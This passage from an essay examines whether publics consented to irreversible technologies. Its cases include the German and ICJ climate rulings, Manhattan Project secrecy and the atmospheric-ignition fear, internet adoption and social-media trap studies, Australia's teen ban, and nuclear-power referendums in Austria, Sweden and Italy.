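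Agriculture and fossil fuels are therefore irreversible in nearly opposite ways. People can't stop farming without mass starvation, though many abandoned fields would grow back into woodland within a lifetime. They could replace fossil fuels over a few decades without starving, but the warming would remain.

### How courts have treated the burden on later people

In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a complaint by a group of mostly young people against the country's 2019 climate law. The law required Germany to cut emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 but set no targets for later years. The court used an expert council's estimate that Germany could release about 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onward and still do its share to keep warming well below 2°C. Under the law, less than one billion tonnes of that would be left after 2030.

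Almost everything people do still involves emissions, directly or indirectly. The court reasoned that a German who was 15 in 2021 might therefore face severe restrictions on travel, heating and work in her thirties, because the state had let an earlier generation use up the budget. It held that the constitution protects freedom over time, so the legislature must spread the burden more fairly, and it ordered new rules for the years after 2030. Within months, parliament raised the target for cutting emissions by 2030 to 65%, set a target of 88% by 2040 and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

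The court did not find that the original 2030 target was unconstitutional or that Germany had failed in its duty to protect people from climate harm. It also rejected the claims of complainants living in Bangladesh and Nepal. The successful complainants were already alive, so the ruling gave the unborn no enforceable rights. It did hold that the state has a duty to protect the natural basis of life for future generations, which is close to Hubin's idea that duties can concern future people without being owed to them. Unlike the Future Generations Commissioner in Wales, the court could force the legislature to act.

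A group of law students from Pacific islands started a campaign for the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, to give an opinion on states' climate obligations to one another. The government of Vanuatu adopted the campaign, and the UN General Assembly put the question to the court in 2023. In its unanimous advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the court held that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, even if they have not joined the climate treaties. A state that fails to take appropriate action, for example by licensing new oil exploration or subsidizing fossil fuels, may be acting unlawfully. It could then have to stop, and to pay compensation if another state can show a sufficient causal link to its losses.

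The opinion isn't binding, although national courts can draw on it. The judges did not ban fossil fuels, name a country that had broken the law or award any money. They treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting existing duties, not as a separate duty that somebody could sue over. They also set no date from which states should have known enough to be responsible. That date could greatly affect a claim for compensation. Counting from 1965 would cover about four-fifths of all fossil-fuel emissions, and counting from 1990, when the IPCC published its first report, a little under 60%.

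## How nuclear weapons were built in secret

During the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt's government built the atomic bomb without telling the public or most of Congress. More than 100,000 people worked for the Manhattan Project, the army programme that made it, but nearly all Americans first heard of it on 6 August 1945, when President Harry Truman announced that the United States had bombed Hiroshima. The president who ordered the work and the Congress that funded it were both elected, so the case raises the question of whether a government can authorize something on behalf of a public that it doesn't tell.

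### Who knew and who decided

In October 1941 Roosevelt restricted discussion of atomic policy to six men, including himself and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. On 28 December 1942 he approved full-scale plants, and the cost eventually exceeded $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. He feared that Germany would build a bomb first. German scientists had made little progress, but the Allies did not learn this until an intelligence mission in 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010).

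The leaders of the House and Senate knew why the Manhattan Project mattered and hid money for it in larger spending bills, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. In 1944 Congress approved $800 million for it in a clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

Other legislators learned very little when they asked. In February, Stimson's deputy, Patterson (1945), told him in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that he had just asked a House subcommittee for more money. In a closed session, Patterson said the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee raised no objection. But Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, insisted that he had a duty to find out what the money was for and threatened to demand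 an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He advised Stimson to show Engel some rough figures for land, housing and roads, which he expected would satisfy Engel for a while.

Truman had been easier to satisfy. In 1943, as a senator leading a committee that investigated waste in war spending, he stopped asking about one of the project's plants when Stimson told him it was secret. Roosevelt did not tell Truman about the bomb even after Truman became vice president in January 1945. Stimson first mentioned it to him on 12 April, hours after Roosevelt died, and briefed him fully on 25 April. For that briefing, Groves, who ran the project, predicted in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the bomb would shorten the war and that the United States would be much safer if it kept its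 lead. By then the government had built the plants and spent most of the money, and the first test was 12 weeks away. Groves wrote in his memoirs that Truman's decision was essentially not to interfere with existing plans.

In May Stimson set up the Interim Committee, eight officials and scientists, to advise on the bomb until Congress could create a permanent body. On 1 June they concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The target was to be a war plant or military installation with homes around it. One member, Ralph Bard of the navy, later changed his mind and asked that Japan be given a few days' warning.

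Roosevelt and Congress were both entitled to make wartime decisions that bound people who disagreed. But voters also have to be able to hold them to account, and Americans re-elected Roosevelt in November 1944 without knowing that he was building the bomb. Most members of Congress didn't know either. They approved money for the project without being told what it was for, so their votes didn't amount to consent, even if the officials who requested the money sincerely believed that the country needed the bomb.

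### Dissent inside the project

The project's scientists knew what they were building, and some in Chicago objected to the plans for using it. A committee under the physicist James Franck reported on 11 June that other countries might have bombs within ten years; the Soviet Union tested its first after four. The committee's members feared that a surprise attack on an already defeated Japan could make an arms race impossible to prevent, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016). They wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb over an uninhabited area in front of international representatives, as La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan* describes.

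Franck's committee doubted that Americans would approve of their country being the first to use such a weapon if they knew what it did. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85% approved of the atomic bombings of Japan. The committee may have misjudged the public, but respondents answered after both bombings, as Japan was surrendering, and few could have known that anyone had proposed an alternative.

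Four senior physicists who advised the Interim Committee, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, considered a demonstration of the bomb and rejected it. They wrote that they could propose none likely to end the war (reprinted in JF Ptak Science Books, 2008). They added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised.

*A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, the day after the first test, begins by mentioning "discoveries of which the people of the United States are not aware". Leo Szilard, a physicist who had urged Roosevelt in 1939 to start atomic research, and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Groves had the petition classified and made sure Truman didn't see it, according to WGBH. Someone later sorted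 the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when each had left the project, possibly to retaliate against them.

The same month, the laboratory's managers polled its scientists by secret ballot on how to use the bomb. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the scientific staff in the sections he polled.

| Option | Votes | Share |
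|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
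| Keep it as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Only 23 voters chose the option closest to what the government did three weeks later. But 131 of the 150 accepted full use of the bomb if Japan still refused to surrender, and a "military demonstration" could have meant anything from a blast over an empty naval base to an attack on a town. No option concerned whether the United States should have the bomb at all. According to CERN Courier, few people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had questioned whether to continue even when Germany was close to defeat. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, after he heard that Germany had given up on building a bomb.

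### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists in Berkeley whether an atomic explosion might be hot enough to make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy, it might spread and burn the entire atmosphere. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who was there. Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, while Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction incredibly unlikely.

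Teller later examined the question more thoroughly with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, in a paper that Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. Fusion can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy than it loses, so they compared the gains with the losses, most of which come from radiation. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they assumed the more dangerous value. The losses were still larger at every temperature. They concluded, without giving a probability, that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

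The famous estimate of the chance that the bomb would vaporize the earth comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation put it slightly lower. Bethe denied this in the 1970s, writing that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Soon after the war he had been a little more cautious, telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported.

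Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure of about three in a million. Bethe told him, through a colleague, that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". But Compton apparently never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that Compton did regard that risk as the most the project could accept.

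Bethe was almost certainly right about the physics. Compton's limit still matters, because if Kent is right, one man decided how much risk of extinction was acceptable for everyone. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The war killed more people than that on an average day, so the limit looks less reckless if the alternative was a Nazi victory. But this calculation leaves out everyone who would never have been born, and it includes people in neutral countries as if they had accepted the risk. Kent argues that people should agree on acceptable limits well before any such experiment, and that the debate should include experts with no stake in it. No such debate took place, because the Los Alamos paper stayed classified until 1973 and the public knew little of the fear before 1959, according to Nautilus'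 *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

Compton had already taken a smaller risk on other people's behalf. In 1942 he let Fermi build the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field in Chicago, knowing that a runaway reaction there would be a disaster. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes his later explanation of why he did not tell the university's president: "the only answer he could have given would have been—No."

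### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and American officials began to argue about whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, potentially a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. In October Oppenheimer chaired a meeting of the General Advisory Committee, which advised the new Atomic Energy Commission on science. All eight members present opposed a crash programme, and six thought the United States should never build the weapon. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to join in renouncing it. The committee also asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement of policy.

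Truman then asked three senior officials for advice. On 31 January 1950, in a meeting of about seven minutes, he asked them whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he ordered the work to continue.

Truman announced this decision the same day, so Americans knew about the hydrogen bomb before it existed and could have voted against the people who wanted it. But most of the debate had been secret, and voters knew little about what the committee had said. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, they got their first real look at the programme in March 1954, when a test at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands, was more than twice as powerful as predicted. Fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat.

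The United States governed the Marshall Islands, but the islanders could not vote in American elections. In February 1946 an American officer asked the 167 inhabitants of Bikini to leave, for the good of mankind, so that the navy could test bombs there. Their leader, Juda, agreed. The navy was already preparing the tests, so he probably could not have refused.

### Dahl and the case for guardians

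Defenders of the Manhattan Project's secrecy usually argue that any public discussion would have helped Germany. Democracies often keep military plans secret, and few people would say the Allies needed public consent for the Normandy landings. According to Atomic Archive, secrecy also had the advantage of letting officials make decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations". That freedom may be why the project finished so quickly, but it is also what a critic would object to.

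The argument about Germany is strong for 1942, when nobody in Washington knew how far the Germans had got. It was much weaker by the end of 1944, and it can't justify keeping the public out of the hydrogen bomb debate in 1949. Secrecy also worked better against Congress than against spies, and Stalin knew about the bomb well before Truman did. The project's security officers opened more than 1,500 leak investigations (Aftergood 2014, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*), and in 1944 officials still believed that they had stopped all serious espionage (Aftergood 2014, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*).

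In a 1953 essay that Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes, the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy. He developed the point in his 1985 book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a lecture based on the book, compares democracy with guardianship, which is rule by a small group who are supposed to have superior knowledge and the virtue to use it for the public good. Plato gave the classic argument for guardianship. Dahl thinks that probably no other policy supports it better than nuclear weapons policy, because the subject is so complex and mistakes could kill so many people.

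Dahl then asks what the guardians would have to know to decide whether nuclear war could ever be justified, whether a country may threaten it to deter an enemy, when to use the weapons, what to aim them at, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Each question involves both facts and moral judgement. Whether deterrence is acceptable, for example, depends partly on how likely it is to fail, how bad a nuclear war would be compared with Soviet domination, and whether people should aim for the best outcome or try above all to avoid the worst. Engineers and generals know more than other people about missiles, but Dahl sees no reason to think they are better at these moral judgements. He suspects that their specialization may even dull their moral sense.

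Compton's limit was a judgment about how high a chance of igniting the atmosphere was acceptable. A physicist could in principle calculate the chance, but could not use physics to determine how much risk the rest of humanity should accept.

Dahl's case against guardianship requires only that the guardians have no more moral competence than ordinary voters. If nobody has a superior claim to decide, everyone's view should count, and voters can at least dismiss leaders whose choices they know about. Schaefer (1986), in *Review of Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, reports that Dahl accepts some delegation to better-informed people and that his remedy is an informed public, which modern communications could make possible. This works for broad questions such as deterrence, but doesn't help much when a president has a few minutes to decide whether to launch, or when the relevant facts are secret. Van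 Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, concludes that nuclear weapons are not sufficiently compatible with democracy under any view of what nuclear strategy requires.

### Whether the knowledge can be lost

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that people could, in an important sense, uninvent nuclear weapons, contrary to a common view. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which a person can write down and send to someone else, from tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and mostly pass on in person. A recipe is explicit, while a baker's feel for when dough is ready is tacit. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, their tacit knowledge would die with them, and anyone who wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent much of it.

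Two researchers recount in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to go to Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. More recently, American engineers refurbishing old warheads found that they no longer knew how to make one of the materials, and spent years relearning how.

The "Nth Country" experiment, run in the 1960s by the US government's Livermore laboratory, seems to support the opposite view. The laboratory hired a few young physicists with no weapons experience and asked them to design a bomb from published information alone. By 1967 they had a design that experts considered credible. This suggests that losing the designers would not protect the world for long, especially since everyone now knows that the bomb is possible. But the physicists never had to build anything, so they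 did not need the craft skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe. A world that gave up nuclear weapons would probably need some years to rebuild them, depending on what else it had dismantled, but it would not be permanently safe.

South Africa shows that a country can give up its nuclear weapons. It built six in secret, and around 1990 President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled and the design documents destroyed. He told the public in 1993. Most South Africans could not vote during this time, so they consented to neither the building nor the dismantling. But the scientists still had what they had learned, and the country kept its enriched uranium. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that lasting disarmament requires taking apart a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, as well as the warheads.

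No population depends on nuclear weapons as it depends on farming, so the world could abandon them without anyone starving. The main obstacle is that no government wants to disarm while its rivals might keep or rebuild their weapons.

### Limits agreed afterwards

Governments began looking for ways to control the bomb almost immediately. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by a group of American officials and advisers, proposed international control of all nuclear materials. *Bomb Control*, in Issues in Science and Technology, treats the report as the start of American arms control. The Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States presented to the UN.

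Britain's government also began its bomb program in secret. In January 1947 the Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, and five other ministers decided to build a bomb, and Parliament heard about it only in 1948, in a brief answer to a question. In July 2016, after an open debate, the House of Commons voted by 472 to 117 to replace the submarines that carry Britain's nuclear missiles. Elected members thereby ratified the program, but they were deciding whether to keep nuclear weapons when other countries already had them, which isn't the choice Attlee faced.

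The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the nearest thing to a worldwide agreement on nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-armed states it recognizes promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and the other members promised not to acquire the weapons. The treaty required members to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Most members accepted the five arsenals as a fact they could not change and bargained for limits on them. Many are dissatisfied with the result, and in 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. It took effect among its members in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

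The limits helped reduce the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 now, mostly because the United States and Russia dismantled so many. But hopes of further reductions have faded, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025). New START, the last treaty that limited the two countries' long-range weapons, permitted only one extension, which they used in 2021. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

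## How the internet spread by individual adoption

Unlike the atomic bomb, the internet spread as millions of people openly chose to join it. About one American adult in seven was online in 1995, about half were by 2000, and more than nine in ten are now. Whether these figures can be treated as a kind of vote depends on what people were choosing when they went online and what officials had already decided for them.

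### What officials and Congress decided

The American government paid for the early network. In 1966 Robert Taylor, an official at the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, asked his director for money to link the computers of researchers the agency funded. By his own account, he got a million dollars after a 20-minute conversation. The resulting network, ARPANET, carried its first message in October 1969. Congress approved the agency's budget but never voted separately on the network, and few people outside computer science had reason to care.

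In the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF) began a larger network, NSFNET. Its central backbone of high-capacity lines joined the regional networks of universities. The High-Performance Computing Act of 1991, sponsored by Senator Al Gore, authorized money for supercomputers and a faster network for research and education. Congress held hearings on the bill and passed it with little opposition, mainly to help American science and industry compete.

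Opening the network to business mattered more, but it happened in steps that are hard to date. Living Internet, a history site, dates the change to March 1991, when NSF let companies' research arms use the network for open scholarly work. But the acceptable use policy of June 1992 still limited the backbone to research and education (NSFNET, 1992). Curran (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, recalls significant changes in both 1991 and 1992.

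Stephen Wolff, who ran NSF's networking division, let commercial email services such as CompuServe connect to its network, arguing that researchers might need to write to the services' customers. *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020) suggests that this argument was a stretch, and that Wolff wanted to attract private investment that could support academic users permanently. In 1992 Congressman Rick Boucher helped him by sponsoring an amendment that let NSF allow other uses if they tended to make the network better for research.

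According to the *Commercialization of the Internet summary report*, Wolff distinguished commercialization, letting businesses use the network, from privatization, ending the government's role in providing or subsidizing it. NSF largely completed the privatization on 30 April 1995, when it retired the backbone and left the traffic to commercial carriers. A House subcommittee had held hearings, but much of the controversy was about whether NSF's arrangement with the backbone's operator was fair to competing networks. NSF's choices also laid the foundation for unregulated connections between commercial backbones, according to the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*.

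The Telecommunications Act of 1996 received the most public debate of these decisions. It passed the House by 414 votes to 16 and the Senate by 91 to 5. Most of the debate was about competition between telephone and cable companies. The internet provision that drew the most attention banned sending indecent material to minors, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1997. Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, drew much less attention. The House had approved an early version by 420 votes to 4. Social media companies later relied heavily on Section 230.

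Congress and NSF were entitled to make these decisions and made them openly, so the internet had more authorization than most technologies do. But each decision was narrow, and nobody asked Americans whether banks, schools and employers should be able to assume that everyone is online, or whether most websites should rely on advertising that tracks their visitors. Few people could have framed those questions in 1991, when the World Wide Web became public. People in other countries had no vote on any of these decisions, although by November 1992 a third of the 7,500 networks connected to NSFNET were outside the United States.

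### Why staying out gets harder

A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful as more people use it. The first person with an email address has nobody to write to, but ten users can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Growth can also leave people who don't join worse off. If a children's football club starts posting its match times only in a group chat, a father without the app misses matches he would once have heard about by phone.

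A small model shows how these two effects can trap people. Suppose 100 students live in a dormitory and a new app appears. Let x be the share of the other students who have joined, and measure everything in dollars a month, compared with a world without the app. A member gets $2 worth of entertainment. But people talk less at dinner because they are looking at their phones, which leaves everyone, member or not, up to $6 worse off. A student who stays out also misses up to $4 worth of invitations. Both losses grow in proportion to x, so joining is worth 2 − 6x, and staying out is worth −6x − 4x, or −10x.

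| Other students who have joined | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 | $0 | $2 |
| Half | −$1 | −$5 | $4 |
| All | −$4 | −$10 | $6 |

Each student is better off joining no matter how many others do, so all 100 join, and each ends up $4 worse off than if nobody had. The earliest members gained at first, and became worse off than if the app didn't exist only once more than a third of the other students had joined. A student who now deletes the app alone ends up $10 worse off instead of $4. If all 100 delete it, they return to zero, but each could then gain $2 by quietly reinstalling it, so somebody would have to enforce an agreement to stay off it.

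A duller app would be easier to quit. If using it cost a member $1 instead of giving her $2, students would still join once more than a quarter of the others had. But if they all quit together, nobody would want to be the first to return, so they would only need to do it once.

Pressure to join doesn't prove that people regret the result. If the app did only $1 of damage to conversation at dinner, staying out would still cost a student $5 once everyone else had joined, but each member would be $1 better off than if the app didn't exist. Only evidence about real products can show which case applies.

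### What students would pay for everyone to leave

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of trap in TikTok and Instagram. They recruited American college students through a student survey company in the summer of 2023. According to the paper's 2024 version, the final samples were 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users, 235 Instagram users and 25 non-users, and, for comparison, 272 users of map apps.

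The researchers first asked each student how much money she would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. A computer would later draw a random offer for one student at each university. If the offer was higher than the amount she had named, she would be paid the offer to deactivate. Students therefore had no reason to exaggerate, since asking for too much could only lose them an offer they would have liked.

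They then told her they might carry out a mass deactivation at her university if they could recruit two-thirds of its students. They asked whether she wanted all participating students, including herself, to deactivate their accounts, and how much she would pay for that or need to be paid to accept it.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, users wanted $55 to leave TikTok by themselves but would pay $24 for everyone to leave. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $6. (An earlier draft, from 2023, gave $59 and $28 for TikTok.) Some 60% of TikTok users would pay something for everyone to leave, but only 46% of Instagram users would. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76% gave for Instagram and 40% for TikTok.

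This is good evidence that many of these students were in a trap, but the dollar amounts are less certain. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would rather live in a world without it, far fewer than the 60% who would pay for everyone to leave. Many users also refused to take part, and they probably liked the apps more. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% preferred a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed.

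The researchers promised to pay the other students whatever they required for a mass deactivation, so some participants may have chosen it partly to get their classmates paid. Other features of the design may have led the study to underestimate the trap. Students put the chance of a mass Instagram deactivation at only about 45%. On average, 60% of their mutual friends on Instagram were fellow college students, so a mass deactivation would still have left many friends on the platform.

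*Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study of a proposed American ban on TikTok, found that people valued alternative apps much more if everyone had to leave TikTok than if they left on their own. This suggests that leaving is hard partly because other people stay.

Neither study supports the same conclusion about the internet as a whole. College students are unusually heavy users of social media, and older people may be less afraid of missing out. Map apps also need the internet, and only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without them. Most of the students might well have paid a lot to keep the internet while also paying to get rid of TikTok.

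### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

If people stay on a platform mainly because others do, a law could let them leave together. Since 10 December 2025 Australia has required ten services, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Platforms can face large fines, but children and parents face no penalty. *Early Lessons from Australia's Teen Social Media Ban* (Jahangir and Scott, 2026) reports that the platforms had removed or restricted more than 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026.

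Most children kept using social media after Australia's ban. *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by the online safety regulator eSafety, compares surveys from just before the ban with surveys about three months after it. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share using social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Anadolu's *Australia sees small drop in youth social media account ownership* (2026). A separate study in the British Medical Journal found that 86% of those aged 12 to 16 still used social media after three months, and that only 66% had encountered an age check, according to Zon.it's *Divieto social agli under 16*.

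Weak enforcement explains much of this. Half of the children who still had accounts told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban* reports that the government had doubled the maximum fine to A$109.2 million by October 2026, when the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected the regulator to take five platforms to court. Opponents have challenged the law in Australia's High Court, arguing partly that it violates the right to political communication, according to CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*.

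Even so, social pressure may have eased a little. The share of children who agreed that "kids my age who don't have social media are missing out" fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and fewer parents felt they had to allow what other parents allowed. This is roughly what the dormitory model predicts when some members leave, although children may have changed their answers because adults had just spent months telling them that social media was bad for them. Three months is also a short time, and Louise Holly, a researcher at the University of Geneva quoted in Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026), thinks it was unrealistic to expect habits to change immediately.

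The results so far show that a partly enforced ban can be hardest on those who obey it. If a girl's parents delete her account while four-fifths of her age group stay online, she faces most of the disadvantages of leaving but gets few of the benefits she would get if her peers left too.

The ban also doesn't give children the consent they lacked before, since adults both built the platforms and restricted them. About two-thirds of parents support the restrictions, but eSafety has not yet asked children whether they support them. Parliament acted as the children's trustee, and many of them will have a say in the law as voters within a few years.

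### Leaving a service and leaving the network

In the late 2000s millions of Americans left MySpace for Facebook, and more recently many Twitter users moved to Bluesky. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) describes the move to Bluesky as an unusually broad and sustained shift, but only a partial exit. Even a complete exit would have left Twitter's former users just as dependent on the internet. Australian children reported using messaging apps and online games more often after the ban.

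Governments can switch off the internet within hours. Egypt did so on 28 January 2011, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak, but for the first few days it left running one provider that served the stock exchange. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development put the direct cost of the five-day shutdown at at least $90 million, excluding lost business in areas such as tourism. In August 2019 India's government cut off Kashmir's internet, and for months some residents took a train out of the valley to fill in job applications at internet cafés. Afghanistan lost its internet and mobile service on 29 September 2025, after the Taliban had cut fibre-optic connections in several provinces to prevent what they called immorality. Banks and airports could barely work, and service returned after about two days.

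A planned withdrawal would be less disruptive than these shutdowns, which were sudden and often came with curfews or violence. Over 20 years, a country could reopen bank branches, print forms and train clerks. But its companies would lose business to foreign rivals that had stayed online, and it would have to rebuild the offices, skills and habits that the internet had replaced. A Londoner who loses her job today could delete her social media accounts without much difficulty, but she couldn't easily give up the internet, because people normally claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for someone in her position, on a website.

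The internet has therefore become hard to undo in much the same way as farming, because people depend on it rather than because it caused physical damage. This took about 30 years, compared with several thousand for farming. The internet would still be easier to reverse. Most people alive today grew up in households without it, and nearly all of the world's eight billion people would survive its orderly removal, though few would accept what they would lose.

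### Adoption as evidence of consent

Someone who bought a modem in 1995 could easily have lived without one. She knew roughly what she was paying for and could cancel her subscription the next month, so she consented to it about as fully as anyone consents to a purchase. A warehouse worker who buys a smartphone in 2026 because his employer sends out shifts only through an app is mostly acquiescing, as is a customer who starts banking online because the bank closed its branch.

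Even the woman with the modem agreed only to her own connection, much as the early farmer agreed only to her patch of barley. She did not agree to a world in which warehouses no longer post shifts on a noticeboard. The claim that people consent to AI by using chatbots is weak for the same reason.

The public might have accepted the internet if asked beforehand. Most people would probably vote to keep it now, and many have gained far more from it than they lost. Such a vote would only ratify the change after the fact, but it would at least settle whether the public wants the internet to be widely adopted. Sales figures can't settle this, because customers choose only whether to join themselves.

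## Technologies on which publics were asked first

Some publics have had a chance to refuse a technology before they came to depend on it. Most examples involve nuclear power or genetic engineering, in rich democracies, between the 1970s and the 2000s. People refused in some cases and agreed in others, and several countries have since reopened the question.

### Votes on nuclear power

Austria's parliament voted unanimously to build a nuclear power plant, and work began at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in 1972. In 1976 the government started a campaign to persuade people that nuclear power was safe, but it set off an argument that led to large demonstrations. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who supported the plant, agreed to hold a referendum on a law that would let it start up. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% voted against the law, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of nearly 3.2 million.

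Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, though he stayed in office, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor. But Austrians had argued about the plant for two years and could stop it by voting no, so the referendum met the conditions of consent about as well as a national vote can. Parliament banned nuclear power in December 1978 and wrote the ban into constitutional law in 1999. The finished plant never ran. It had cost about €1.4 billion in recent prices, roughly €185 per Austrian at the time.

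Sweden held its referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The country had six working reactors and was building others. Voters had three options, and about 3% cast blank votes.

| Option | Share | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9% | Run up to 12 reactors, then phase them out as the need for electricity allows |
| 2 | 39.1% | The same, with more energy conservation and public ownership of future plants |
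| 3 | 38.7% | Build no more, and close the six working reactors within ten years |

All three options ended in a phase-out, so the result can't show how many Swedes wanted to keep nuclear power permanently. Parliament set 2010 as the closing date, but in 2010 it repealed the phase-out with ten reactors still running. Six remain, and they supply about 30% of Sweden's electricity. In June 2026 the government decided that the state would take a 60% stake in a company planning three small reactors near the Ringhals plant (World Nuclear News, *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft*, 2026). *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (Cunnane, 2026) reports that the four parties forming a new government in November agreed to continue the expansion. Two of them, the Centre Party and the Christian Democrats, campaigned for option 3 in 1980.

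Sweden's decision to reverse its nuclear phase-out was authorized, although Swedes never voted on it directly. The 1980 referendum was only advisory, and voters elected eight parliaments between it and the repeal. People under 64 today were too young to vote in 1980, and it would be odd to hold them to the result indefinitely.

In November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster, large majorities of Italian voters chose to repeal three provisions related to nuclear power. These let the government pick a site when a region failed to, paid towns that hosted power plants, and allowed the state electricity company to take part in nuclear projects abroad. Voters were not asked whether the country should have nuclear power, but governments treated the result as a rejection of it, and by 1990 all of Italy's reactors had closed. Silvio Berlusconi's government later passed a law to bring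 nuclear power back. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, about 94% of voters chose to repeal that law.

On 23 September 2026 the Italian Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to another law that prepares for a return to nuclear power. The law doesn't authorize any reactors yet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026). The article also cites a June survey in which about 55% of Italians supported next-generation plants.

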